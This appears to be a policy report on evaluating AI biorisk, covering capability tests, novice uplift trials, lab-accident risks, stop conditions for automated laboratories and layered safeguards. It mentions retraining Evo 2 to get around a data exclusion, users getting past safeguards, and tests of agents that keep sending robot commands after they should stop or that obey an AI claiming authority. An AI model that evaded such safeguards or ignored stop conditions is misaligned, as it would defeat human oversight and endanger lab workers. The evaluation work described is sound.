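OpenAI used both kinds of reasoning in its tests of the GPT-5.6 family. It set an indicative threshold for each test, often at the level that one in five experts would exceed. Four tests relate to its High capability threshold, which concerns helping novices, and three to its Critical threshold, which includes helping experts develop novel threats.

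| OpenAI test | Threshold it informs | Indicative level | Best GPT-5.6 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | High | 31% | 55.5% |
| Errors in published procedures | High | 54% | 43.5% |
| Practical know-how | High | 80% | 84.1% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | High | 36.4% | 48.0% |
| Ranking variants of a gene-therapy carrier | Critical | 0.600 | 0.529 |
| Picking proteins that really bind | Critical | 30% | 7.6% |
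| Designing DNA that beats free software's designs | Critical | 90% | 13.7% |

The models passed three of the four High tests, so OpenAI treated them as High. These results left OpenAI without the evidence it needed to rule out the danger, but did not confirm that the danger existed. OpenAI called its decision precautionary and said that laboratory studies with people might eventually change its conclusion. The best model failed all three Critical tests, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat any of the models as Critical.

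OpenAI's grounds for that conclusion are reasonable but not conclusive. OpenAI assumes that designing new pathogens is an important bottleneck, and it describes all its results as a lower bound because better prompting, more time or other tools might reveal more ability. The model's result on the gene-therapy task was also fairly close to the threshold. The protein-binding score is far below its threshold but harder to interpret. Each problem offered five candidates, only one of which bound, so a random choice would be right 20% of the time, but the model scored only 7.6% over four attempts. One possible reason is that OpenAI did not tell the model how many candidates were genuine, so it may have chosen several or none. If so, the low score partly reflects the format of the test.

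Two of the High tests may be saturated, meaning that models now score too well for the results to distinguish between them. GPT-5.6 scored slightly lower than GPT-5.5 on both, which OpenAI thinks could be noise. On a 60-question test, a score of 84% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so a small difference is weak evidence that one model is more capable than another.

A saturated test is a poor way to rule a danger either in or out. The weight of a result depends on how much more likely it would be from a model over the threshold than from one under it:

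new odds = old odds × P(result | over threshold) / P(result | under threshold).

Suppose that 95% of models over the threshold would pass a new test, along with 10% of those under it. A pass then multiplies the odds that a model is over the threshold by 9.5, and a failure divides them by 18. Suppose that a few years later, 99% of models over the threshold would pass, but so would 95% of those under it. A pass would now multiply the odds by only 1.04. A failure would still be informative, but few models would fail. The company would have to replace the test with a harder one, ideally one closer to the real work, since a more obscure quiz would still measure only knowledge.

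### Testing biological AI tools

A protein or genome model cannot take the VCT, because it works with biological sequences and does not answer questions. Evaluators instead give it a harmless task that needs the same ability as a dangerous one. One example is OpenAI's gene-therapy test, although OpenAI designed it for general-purpose models. The model receives data on 5,000 variants of a virus that gene therapists use as a carrier and predicts how well another 1,000 would package their genetic cargo. Evaluators then score how well its ranking matches laboratory measurements, with 1 meaning a perfect match and 0 meaning no relationship. A simple method based on an existing protein model scores 0.288.

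Good results on such a test show that the model can predict how changes affect one property of one virus, but they are weaker evidence about other viruses or about traits such as the ability to spread between people. A model that does poorly may improve if a user trains it further on better data. A start-up should choose a proxy close to what its tool does best, because a tool for redesigning enzymes could fail a test on viruses and still be very good at redesigning toxins.

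Evaluators can also check which data the developer left out of training. The developers of Evo 2, like those of the original Evo, excluded some viruses, in this case those known to infect humans. Evaluators can verify such an exclusion by searching the training data for what should be missing, then testing whether the model performs much worse on the excluded group than on similar groups it was trained on. The performance test matters because a model may learn general patterns from related organisms that also apply to the excluded group.

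Even when excluding harmful data from training works, the effect may be temporary if the model's weights are open. Chan and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained Evo 2 further on data from 110 harmful viruses that infect humans, which gave it a modest ability to predict one worrying trait. This was far from a weapon, but it showed that others could get around the exclusion by retraining the model. Before releasing an open-weight tool, the developer should have a trusted specialist attempt such retraining in a secure setting. The exclusion is more likely to last if the model stays on the company's servers, because outsiders cannot retrain it without the company's permission.

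Computer scores cannot show whether a design works in a living system, so the strongest evidence comes from building designs in the laboratory. Evaluators can choose designs that cannot harm people, such as fluorescent proteins, which scientists can check by seeing whether they glow. The AI model ESM3 generated a working fluorescent protein that shared only 58% of its sequence with the closest known fluorescent protein.

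In a more demanding example, researchers used the Evo models to design 16 viable bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They generated the genomes starting from one small, known bacteriophage. The results show that these models can help skilled scientists produce a working genome for a simple virus. A computer test would have been less convincing, because a sequence can look realistic and still do nothing.

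The experiment does not establish that the models could design a virus that harms people, because such a virus would have to work in a far more complex host. Chan and colleagues also cite later work in which Evo 2's viable designs stayed close to known bacteriophages, and other studies in which its sequences poorly reproduced the large-scale organisation of real genomes. They distinguish between predicting a property, designing a protein, writing a genome, making a viable organism and giving it hazardous traits. A reviewer should state which of these achievements the evidence supports. The evidence for the Evo models extends as far as making a viable organism, but only for one simple family of viruses.

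Most companies cannot run experiments like this and do not need to. They can use published results for similar tools, as Smith, Rose and colleagues recommend, and pay for laboratory work only when a decision depends on it. But restricting access to a tool may not keep its abilities out of reach. In the GPT-5.6 Sol assessment, SecureBio asked the model to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers that described them. On average, its versions recovered 82% of the originals' published performance. A start-up that plans to withhold its model's weights but publish a detailed paper should find out how well an agent could rebuild the model from that paper.

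## Trials that measure how much the system helps people

Question sets and agent tasks show what a model can do, but misuse also involves a person, who has to ask useful questions, recognise bad answers and often do physical work. In an uplift trial, researchers set everyone the same task, give only some of them the AI system and compare the two groups' success rates.

### How the trials work

Researchers decide at random who gets the AI system. If volunteers could choose, the most technically able might all join the AI group and do better for reasons unrelated to AI. Random assignment tends to even out such differences, though less reliably among ten people than among 150.

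The control group can usually use the internet but not chatbots or AI search summaries. To compare a new model with an older one, a company would need another group that uses the older model.

Volunteers work on a harmless proxy task. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, which reports a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, gives criteria for choosing one. The task must stay safe even when volunteers make mistakes, and it should resemble work that the attacker in the scenario would do with similar equipment. Very few people in the control group should be able to finish it, because otherwise AI could improve the results only slightly. The task should also split into parts that volunteers can attempt even if they failed an earlier one, and the results should depend as little as possible on an observer's opinion.

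Before seeing any results, the researchers choose an endpoint, the outcome by which they will judge the trial. If they instead tested 20 unrelated outcomes at the 5% level, they would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one "significant" difference even if AI had no effect. The people who score the work should not know which group produced it, because someone who expects AI to help might mark a borderline result more generously.

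### The laboratory trial of 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial of this kind so far. Active Site, an American non-profit, ran it between June and August 2025 with 153 people who had at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects. After four hours of training in how to use chatbots, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

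Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. They received goals without instructions and had to pick supplies from a list that included irrelevant items. The endpoint was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus that gene therapists use as a carrier. Couriers mixed the two groups' samples so that the scorers could not tell which group each sample came from.

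Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but no difference was statistically significant across all participants. The difference in growing cells was closest to significance, with 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the control group succeeding. Among the 128 people who attended almost every session, the gap on that task was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and significant. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

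Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later fitted a Bayesian model that pooled results from all the tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was about 1.3, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. This analysis uses more of the data than comparing the four people who finished in one group with the five in the other, but the researchers had not planned it in advance, so its results are only suggestive.

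### Why four completions against five settle little

If one more person with AI had finished and one fewer without it, the headline result would have reversed, with the AI group ahead by 6.5% to 5.3%.

The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the control group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This result is compatible with AI reducing success by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6. With five completions in the control group, the AI group would have needed 13 for the trial's test to find a statistically significant difference. Ten completions, about double the control group's rate, would not have been significant.

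The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the control group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (the number who succeed divided by the number who fail) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* interprets its result as "some confidence there was not a large effect", which is fair. A company that had decided in advance to act on a fivefold increase could use the trial as evidence that mid-2025 models fell short of that threshold for novices. The trial would not support the same conclusion for a twofold threshold, because the interval includes 2. Companies should compare the upper end of the interval with the uplift they are prepared to tolerate, instead of treating a non-significant result as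 evidence of no uplift.

It is hard to know how much uplift is tolerable. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their estimate is informed opinion, and they had overestimated success rates in the 2025 trial, predicting 12% without AI and 27% with it.

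The Los Alamos pilot had the same problem on a smaller scale. Ten employees with no laboratory experience spent about three days trying to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Three of the five who used ChatGPT o1 succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The results after a second attempt are harder to use, because staff helped people who got stuck and the paper's figures for the control group are inconsistent.

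The Los Alamos paper argues that uplift studies should focus on describing how people use AI, because people and laboratories vary too much for significance tests to make sense. Such descriptions can be useful. While preparing the pilot, for example, the researchers noticed that a version of ChatGPT with video and audio repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. But a company with a numerical threshold still needs to estimate the size of the effect, and a trial with ten people is too small to do that precisely.

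### A much larger effect on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found far more uplift when novices worked only on a computer. Participants attempted eight sets of biology tasks, some with several AI models and others with only the internet, and had up to 13 hours for the longest ones.

| Task | Novices with the internet | Novices with AI as well |
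|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Designing DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% |

On the first two tests, novices with AI also beat experts working without it, who averaged 31.0% on the second. Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17% with AI, which is about 3.4 times as high. The study's headline figure, that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate, is higher because it is an odds ratio.

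The design was weaker than the laboratory trial's. Ten people without a science background answered most of the question sets, alternating between working with and without AI on a fixed schedule instead of at random. Another 47, who had studied science or technical subjects and could program, did the longer tasks. Ten people is a small sample, but the same pattern appeared on seven of the eight sets of tasks, so it is unlikely to be due to who happened to take part.

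The two trials' results are compatible because they measured different kinds of success. On a question set, a novice can copy the model's answer. On a test of routine laboratory methods, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices using AI scored 25.3%, so much of the novices' gain probably came from the model's own knowledge, only some of which reached their answers. The questions were also written by experts, whereas novices in the laboratory had to notice and describe problems themselves.

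The control group in the laboratory also had eight weeks to learn from videos, published methods and its own failures. The exception in the table is the long virology task, where AI gave no advantage. This may be because everyone attempting it received a scientific paper describing the method, which would suggest that good sources matter. That explanation is tentative, because missing instructions and some refusals by the models also affected the task.

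Safeguards probably do not explain the difference between the trials. The models used in the laboratory had no filters. The models in the computer study had safeguards, but about 90% of the AI users gave no sign of difficulty getting past them.

Which type of trial is more relevant depends on the product. A start-up selling protein-design software should pay more attention to computer-based trials, because its customers design proteins on a computer. A company selling an AI laboratory assistant also needs evidence from laboratory trials.

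### Is hands-on skill the real barrier?

One explanation for the laboratory result is that chatbots cannot teach people to work with their hands. The virologist Michael Imperiale, quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, says that producing a deadly agent is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells. Both groups in the 2025 trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because a technique is easier to learn by watching someone do it. Over the eight weeks, the AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

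Other results from the same trial do not fit this explanation. Growing cells takes sterile technique and visual judgment, yet more than half of the novices managed it with only the internet. Assembling DNA was much harder, partly because novices had trouble getting the right information. People with AI placed their first orders sooner but were no more likely to order the right things, because the models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and supplies.

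*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) describes an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of participants' conversations with the models, which found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. This suggests that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Such answers can also cause accidents, but in this trial they mainly held people back.

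If manual skill is the main barrier, a better chatbot will help only a little, but if bad advice is the main barrier, each improvement in the models will lower it. Rodriguez and colleagues contrast a mid-2025 model that recommended the wrong DNA fragments and assembly method with a 2026 model that recommended the right ones. This difference makes the 2025 trial a poor guide to current models. Novices might still fail to carry out the better advice, though, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

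In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak go further and claim that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is weak protection. The trial gives this some support, since about one novice in 15 completed the core tasks with no teacher and no AI. But the rest failed even though they had an equipped laboratory and supplies, and worked on separate, partly simplified tasks with harmless materials. An attacker would have to arrange the laboratory and supplies alone and then combine the steps.

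The evidence suggests that a lack of hands-on skill is a barrier for most novices, but that a determined minority can overcome it. A company should not rely on this barrier at all if its product is designed to remove it, for example by watching a user's technique through a camera or by running a laboratory robot.

### Deciding in advance what counts as uplift

Disagreements about what a trial's results mean are easier to settle if the company has fixed its decision rule before seeing them. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The team, from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, used the method on a model before release. It requires a company to define who counts as a non-expert, which stages of an attack the trial covers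 and how large an improvement matters.

The researchers had 527 non-experts write plans for a fictional attacker, but nobody did any laboratory work. In biology, participants had to have passed at least one relevant university-level course but not completed a degree in the field. One group worked without the model and another used it from the start. A third planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with its help on the second. This design let the researchers measure separately whether the model helped people create a plan and whether it helped them improve one.

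Experts scored each stage without knowing which plans had involved the model. The researchers counted uplift as material only if at least one score met two conditions, both when people created plans and when they revised them. The improvement had to be statistically significant after correcting for the number of scores tested, and it had to equal at least a tenth of the scale. On a 0% to 100% scale of estimated success, for example, a rise from 20% to 28% would be too small to count, however many people took part.

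The model gave no material uplift in biology by this rule, even though experts judged that 19% of the biology plans written with its help showed expert-level instruction. It did give material uplift in the radiological part of the study. Amazon added safety training and updated its filters, then repeated the test and found that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

The method makes it harder for a company to move the threshold later, and its condition on effect size prevents a trivial effect in a very large trial from being treated as a cause for concern. However, the experts were judging written plans, so their estimates of success are educated guesses. The laboratory trial suggests that a plan can impress a reader and still fail when someone tries to carry it out.

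The rule is also better at avoiding false alarms than false reassurance. If each comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and the two are independent, both will detect it only 64% of the time, so the rule would miss 36% of real effects. A company deciding whether it can safely leave safeguards off should instead require the trial to show that uplift is below the limit. This usually takes more participants, but it prevents a small, inconclusive trial from being treated as evidence of safety.

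### When a trial outlasts the model

Companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. In a post published by the evaluation organisation METR (2026), a member of the Active Site team says that four people took more than a year to set up the trial, and that four new frontier models came out while it was running. The results appeared in February 2026, about six months after the last session.

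A late result is most useful when it shows substantial uplift, because a more capable successor will probably provide at least as much. The company can then act on the finding without waiting for another trial. A finding of little uplift is less reassuring once a better model arrives, so a company should not cite the 2025 trial as evidence that its 2026 model is safe.

A firm can still use the trial to interpret quicker tests, such as benchmarks. The METR post proposes running large trials about twice a year, each covering several companies' models, and using the results to check what benchmark scores mean in practice. Companies would still run the benchmarks on every release. One trial cannot establish how scores relate to how much a model helps people, so this approach will become more reliable only as results from more trials accumulate.

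A company could also take participants' questions from the transcripts of an old trial, put them to its new model, and have biologists check whether the model still makes the mistakes that held people back. If it does not, the old trial's results are no longer very reassuring. This check would cost far less than a new trial, but it would not show whether novices could carry out the better advice.

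Waiting for a later trial is reasonable only if the company can reverse its decision to release the model. METR's proposal therefore doesn't suit open-weight models, but it does suit hosted ones if the risk in the meantime is tolerable. METR also advises developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they need them, since good filters may take months to develop.

The trial cost $1.9 million, which most companies could not afford but a group of them could. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* announced that the Forum and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention, were funding an upcoming large laboratory study of novices. This was probably the 2025 trial, because Hong and colleagues list both organisations among their funders. Neither appears to have announced results from a second study, so companies should not plan a release around one.

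Trials with experts are less developed than trials with novices, because expert teams are harder to recruit and success is harder to define when the task is to discover something new. Companies have so far relied mainly on written exercises. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that experts' scores in Anthropic's trials were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5. Anthropic's threshold was 2. When a result is this close to the threshold, ordinary variation between participants could push the next one over it, so the company should prepare as if its model had already crossed it.

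## Risks of accidents in legitimate biology

An honest user may cause harm by making a mistake, for instance by skipping a precaution and breathing in what they are growing. A review that looks only for malicious users would miss this person, who asks ordinary questions and would pass any identity check. Researchers find it mildly reassuring when a novice fails in an uplift trial, because an attacker who fails cannot start an outbreak, but that reasoning does not apply to accidents. The Center for Health Security (2025) at Johns Hopkins University wants governance to cover AI that could lead to the "accidental or deliberate" creation of pathogens capable of mass casualties worldwide. Most laboratory accidents are much smaller than that, but they are much more common than attacks.

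### How often laboratories have accidents

The US Federal Select Agent Program regulates laboratories that hold especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. Anyone who holds such material must report every release, meaning an incident that exposes a worker or lets the material escape its containment equipment. In its annual report for 2024, the programme counted 273 releases, of which 231 exposed workers. Employers provided medical monitoring or treatment to 945 people. None of the releases caused illness or spread outside a laboratory.

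The 230 registered institutions reported only 83 of those releases. Unregistered places, such as hospital diagnostic laboratories, accounted for the other 190 and for 876 of the 945 people. A diagnostic laboratory may not know that a patient's sample contains a dangerous organism until someone has opened it on an ordinary bench. The figures suggest that many exposures begin with someone who does not recognise what they are handling. They cannot show which kind of laboratory is safer per experiment, because they do not include how much work each does.

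Worldwide figures are less complete because few countries require laboratories to report accidents, according to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) searched journals and other public reports and found 309 infections, eight deaths and 16 accidental escapes. Procedural errors, which include inadequate training and the wrong protective equipment, caused 69% of the infections. The largest outbreak, of 109 cases, was among students in teaching laboratories and staff in clinical laboratories across 38 American states. Children who lived with them also fell ill.

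Blacksell and colleagues warn that relying on public reports biases their results. Their total averages about 14 infections a year worldwide, which is surely too low. When researchers surveyed about 5,000 laboratories in 1951, they found 1,342 infections, though safety practices were worse then.

### How AI could cause accidents

A chatbot can give wrong safety advice as confidently as right advice. *LabSafety Bench* (2024) tested 19 models on laboratory safety with 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic scenarios. No model was flawless, and the models adapted poorly to complex situations. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs*, the published version, warns in its abstract that an "illusion of understanding" may lead researchers to trust unsafe answers. Newer models may do better, so a company should run the test on its own system instead of relying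 on the published scores.

Bad safety advice is harder to notice than bad scientific advice. In the 2025 laboratory trial, the models' frequent errors mostly made experiments fail, so the novices could at least see that something was wrong. A missing precaution usually has no visible effect, because most lapses do not infect anyone, so the user may repeat the mistake for months and grow more confident each time.

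Good advice can also cause accidents by leading people to attempt work beyond their training or facilities. The Belfer Center at Harvard expects models to substitute for some of the tacit knowledge that scientists acquired over decades. But scientists also learned to work safely in that time, including which steps throw droplets into the air and when to discard a suspicious culture. Someone who gets only the procedure from a chatbot may not realize they lack this knowledge.

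Agents and automated laboratories can remove the competent person from the experiment. In a self-driving laboratory, an AI system chooses experiments, robots carry them out, and the system uses the results to choose what to try next. *Safe-SDL* (2026) notes that ordinary safety rules assume someone is present to notice contamination or failing equipment. It uses the term "Syntax-to-Safety Gap" for cases where a command is valid as code but physically dangerous. For example, a robot might accept an instruction to shake an open plate at top speed, spraying its contents around the room. An agent told only to increase yield might also move to a larger volume than the laboratory is approved to handle.

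Automation will also prevent some accidents, since robots can't get needlestick injuries and their operators can stand outside the room. The danger from autonomous biology is still mostly in the future. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an agent has conducted unsupervised experiments to create a dangerous organism.

### GovAI's biosafety agenda

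In their August 2026 agenda for GovAI, Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman argue that accidents deserve more attention, partly because more people are attempting ambitious experiments. They note that accidents are a well-documented source of harm in both legitimate research and illicit weapons programmes. They also expect AI to decentralise the work, which may create more "gray zone" actors: under-resourced laboratories, hobbyists and newcomers with benign or ambiguous intentions who handle dangerous materials outside standard safety protocols or at their margins.

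The record of past accidents is solid, but the prediction that AI will add to them is still a forecast. It depends on both the amount of work and the risk in each experiment:

expected accidents = number of experiments × chance of an accident in each.

If AI tripled the number of experiments and better advice halved the risk in each, accidents would still rise by half. If the number of experiments rose by only 50%, the same improvement would reduce accidents by a quarter. Nobody has good figures for how much AI would increase the number of experiments or reduce the risk in each.

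Sudarshan and Hersman propose four priority measures. Managed access to the riskiest models and tools would require users to have biosafety certification or similar assurances, among other conditions. A central registry would collect AI-related incidents and near misses, building on existing schemes such as the Federal Select Agent Program. Insurers, funders and investors would take biosafety standards into account. Self-driving laboratories would have physical containment standards and stop conditions, which define when an experiment must halt for review.

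The registry would help most with the missing evidence, provided laboratories could report near misses without fear of punishment. Certification and financial pressure may have less effect on gray zone actors, even though the agenda is partly about them. A hobbyist who downloads an open-weight model needs no certificate to run it and may have no insurer or investor, so the AI system's responses may be the only safety check.

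### Questions for the review

A company whose AI system helps with laboratory work can therefore test how the system handles hazards that an honest user has overlooked, and none of these tests requires a dangerous organism.

Testers can check whether the system states which of the four biosafety levels, from basic precautions to maximum containment, a project needs. They can describe routine projects for which published guidance gives the right level, then ask a biosafety officer to mark the answers. Most requests should not mention safety, because a novice may not think to ask about it. Some should leave out an important fact, such as the organism or the volume, to see whether the system asks for it or guesses. Reviewers should count answers that are too lax separately from those that are too strict, because averaging them could hide dangerous mistakes.

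Testers can check whether the system flags work that requires approval by giving it short project summaries and a fictional university's rulebook, since real rules vary between countries and institutions. The company should report how many of the projects that needed approval the system missed, rather than its overall accuracy. Very few real projects need special permission, so a system that never flagged anything would still score almost perfectly on accuracy. For example, the US Federal Select Agent Program must approve certain experiments in advance, and in 2024 it received only two requests that met its definition of those experiments.

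Homeland Security News Wire asks whether an agent can "recognize, resist, and report a dangerous path" that emerges from a permissible goal. To check this, testers can start a simulated project and change one fact partway through, so that a delivery label doesn't match the order, for example, or a log shows that a safety cabinet's fan has stopped. They should also run the project without the change to learn how often the system raises false alarms. Laboratory hazards can be hard to see, as with transparent glassware. For systems that interpret images, *LABSHIELD* (2026) offers a benchmark covering hazard recognition and safe decisions at different levels of risk.

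To test whether an agent stops and waits for human approval, testers can connect it to a simulated robot, or to a real one that moves coloured water, and check whether it sends any command after it should have stopped. They should repeat the test with a supervisor who does not reply, one who urges the agent to hurry, and another AI agent that claims to have authority. Even after thirty runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be almost 10% (at 95% confidence). The laboratory's control software should therefore block the equipment until a person approves, whatever commands the model sends.

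### Stop conditions for automated laboratories

*Safe-SDL* proposes a way to build such a block. The agent submits a request, and the control software reserves the equipment and records its current state. The software then simulates the operation and checks the result against fixed limits before the robot moves. Afterwards, it checks that the laboratory is in the expected state. If any stage fails, the software aborts the operation and leaves a record for investigators.

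While the robot is working, a separate controller watches the measurements and changes the agent's commands only as much as safety requires. Suppose an incubator must stay below 40°C. The safety margin is *h* = 40 − *T*, where *T* is the current temperature, and the controller lets this margin shrink no faster than *γh*, where *γ* is a constant that the designers choose. If the agent directly sets the heating rate *u*, the rule becomes

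*u* ≤ *γ*(40 − *T*).

With *γ* = 0.5 per minute, an agent that requests heating of 3°C a minute when the incubator is at 38°C gets only 1°C a minute. At 40°C it gets none. This protection works even if the agent's plan is wrong, but it depends on an accurate thermometer and a heater that responds.

A controller cannot directly measure many biological hazards, such as the development of drug resistance in a culture. As well as measurements, stop conditions therefore have to include events such as unexpected growth, a lost sensor signal, or a request for an organism or volume outside the approved plan.

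Stopping can also be dangerous if the robot freezes while a container is open. *Safe-SDL* calls for a rollback after a failed operation, an idea borrowed from databases, but some physical steps, such as mixing two liquids, can't be undone. Designers should specify a safe resting state for each stop condition, perhaps with lids closed and ventilation running, and test that the equipment reaches it.

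The person who approves a restart has to understand the experiment and have time to review it. Someone who receives forty requests a day will probably start approving them without checking, so it is better to require approval at a few important points than at every step. In *Perspectives for artificial intelligence in bioprocess automation*, Helleckes, Putz and colleagues favour combining AI decisions with sustained human involvement over full autonomy, partly because of the complexity and safety requirements of biological processes.

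### Are accidents the laboratory's responsibility?

AI suppliers can object that laboratories and their biosafety committees are already responsible for preventing accidents. A committee can inspect the room, check people's training and halt a project, while the supplier may see only a few paragraphs of text. Regulated laboratories in the United States also have a good record. The Federal Select Agent Program reports no deaths among laboratory workers, and no known illness among the public, from their work with its listed agents since 2003. Suppliers that tried to duplicate this oversight would probably do it worse, and some users might treat a chatbot's answer as permission to proceed.

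This is a good reason for suppliers not to approve experiments, but committees can only oversee work they know about. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* finds no overarching American biosafety law with enforceable penalties beyond the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers only certain agents and toxins. Most federal research oversight depends on federal funding, and CSET's *Anticipating Biological Risk* finds that this leaves gaps in both what the government regulates and what it can see. Hobbyists may be even less likely to have a committee overseeing their work. *DIY biology a risk in the making*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that consumers can now buy gene-editing kits, while traditional safety frameworks were designed for formal laboratories.

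Even a good biosafety committee cannot correct a fault in the model. If an update introduced a mistaken precaution, the system could repeat it to a thousand laboratories in the same week, and each committee would see only the incident at its own laboratory. The supplier should be responsible for what its system recommends and does, while the laboratory remains responsible for its facilities, its staff and the decision to proceed. A supplier that sells only to institutions with biosafety committees can do a shorter accident review than one that sells to anybody, but it still needs to test whether its agent stops when it should.

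### When safety advice helps an attacker

Measures against accidents and misuse usually support each other, but sometimes they conflict. Suppose an anonymous user says they are growing a pathogen in a spare room and asks how to avoid catching it. The user could be a hobbyist who doesn't know how to work safely or an attacker who wants to survive long enough to finish. If the system refuses to answer, the hobbyist may carry on without protection, but explaining how to make the room safe enough would remove one of the attacker's obstacles, because accidents can also disrupt illicit programmes.

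The system can avoid much of this conflict by advising the user to stop the hazardous work, explaining that it needs a proper containment laboratory, and telling them whom to contact for help. This protects the hobbyist and gives an attacker very little. The system should withhold detailed advice on improvising containment at home, because it would let either of them continue. It should direct anyone who reports an exposure to medical care and urge them to tell the doctor what they handled, because early diagnosis also protects other people.

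How much safety advice an AI system withholds should depend on the pathogen. In Blacksell and colleagues' review, 81% of infections involved pathogens in risk group 2, which can make people ill but are seldom a serious hazard to the wider community. Open safety advice on these pathogens would prevent the most accidents and add little security risk. Restrictions make more sense for the few pathogens that could cause a pandemic, because anyone working with them legitimately should have a biosafety specialist to ask.

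Safeguards against misuse can make accidents more likely. Anthropic sends most of Fable's biology requests to an older model, which may hinder attackers, but if the older model is less accurate about laboratory safety, honest scientists will get worse advice. A company should therefore repeat the containment test on the finished product with its safeguards switched on. A biosafety officer and a security specialist can rate the same answers separately, and the company should write a specific policy for the kinds of questions they disagree on.

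## Judging whether safeguards are adequate

A company can sometimes release a model with dangerous abilities if its safeguards work well enough. The risk that remains with safeguards in place is called residual risk, and the company accepts it by launching the product. To estimate it, reviewers need to know how often the safeguards block harmful requests and how often they block harmless ones. They also have to consider what the model can do, because filters that were adequate for one model may be too weak for a more capable successor.

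### The layers and how they work

Developers usually combine several safeguards because each has gaps. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) describes the main safeguards and their limits.

The developer can start by removing hazardous material from the training data. Software searches the documents for certain terms, or for subtler signs of dangerous content, and discards those it flags. If this works, the model never learns the material. But much of the same knowledge helps people develop vaccines, and a model may use harmless documents to work out some of what was removed. Developers are also experimenting with "unlearning", which is meant to remove specific knowledge after training, though the knowledge sometimes comes back.

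Refusal training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. The developer shows it examples of good refusals and good answers, then rewards it for responses that human or AI raters prefer. This changes how the model responds but leaves its knowledge intact.

Filters are separate programs that check each request before it reaches the model, and often check the answer before the user sees it. A typical filter estimates the probability that the text is harmful and blocks the text if that probability is above a chosen cut-off. Lowering the cut-off blocks more of the dangerous requests but also more of the legitimate ones.

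Managed access gives users different levels of capability according to their verified identity, purpose and institution. Chan and colleagues consider access control the most important layer, because it determines whether a developer can enforce the others.

Monitoring can detect suspicious patterns across many conversations, which a filter that checks one message at a time would miss. It is useful only if someone acts on the results, so reviewers should ask who receives an alert, how quickly they must respond and whether they can suspend an account. Reviewers should also ask what happens after a suspension, because when Anthropic banned the accounts behind the virus grant application it disclosed in September, the operator returned within days.

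All the Forum's member companies include refusal training and automated monitoring of requests and answers in their safety frameworks. Makers of biological AI tools have fewer options. In July 2025 the Forum found that some removed data or controlled access, but that refusal training and misuse detection for these tools existed only in theory, partly because dangerous outputs are hard to define.

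Some proposed safeguards could create new hazards. One experimental idea is to give suspected attackers slow or useless answers without telling them. If the suspect is an honest scientist, a deliberately wrong answer about a biological procedure could cause an accident.

Adding layers of safeguards helps most when the layers fail for different reasons. Suppose refusal training and a filter each miss one dangerous request in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one in a hundred gets past both. But if both react mainly to alarming words, a dangerous request without such words may get past both, and the second layer adds almost no protection. Extra layers can also block more harmless requests. If each wrongly blocks a different 1%, the two together block 2%. Reviewers should therefore test each layer alone and then all of them together.

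### Measuring refusals

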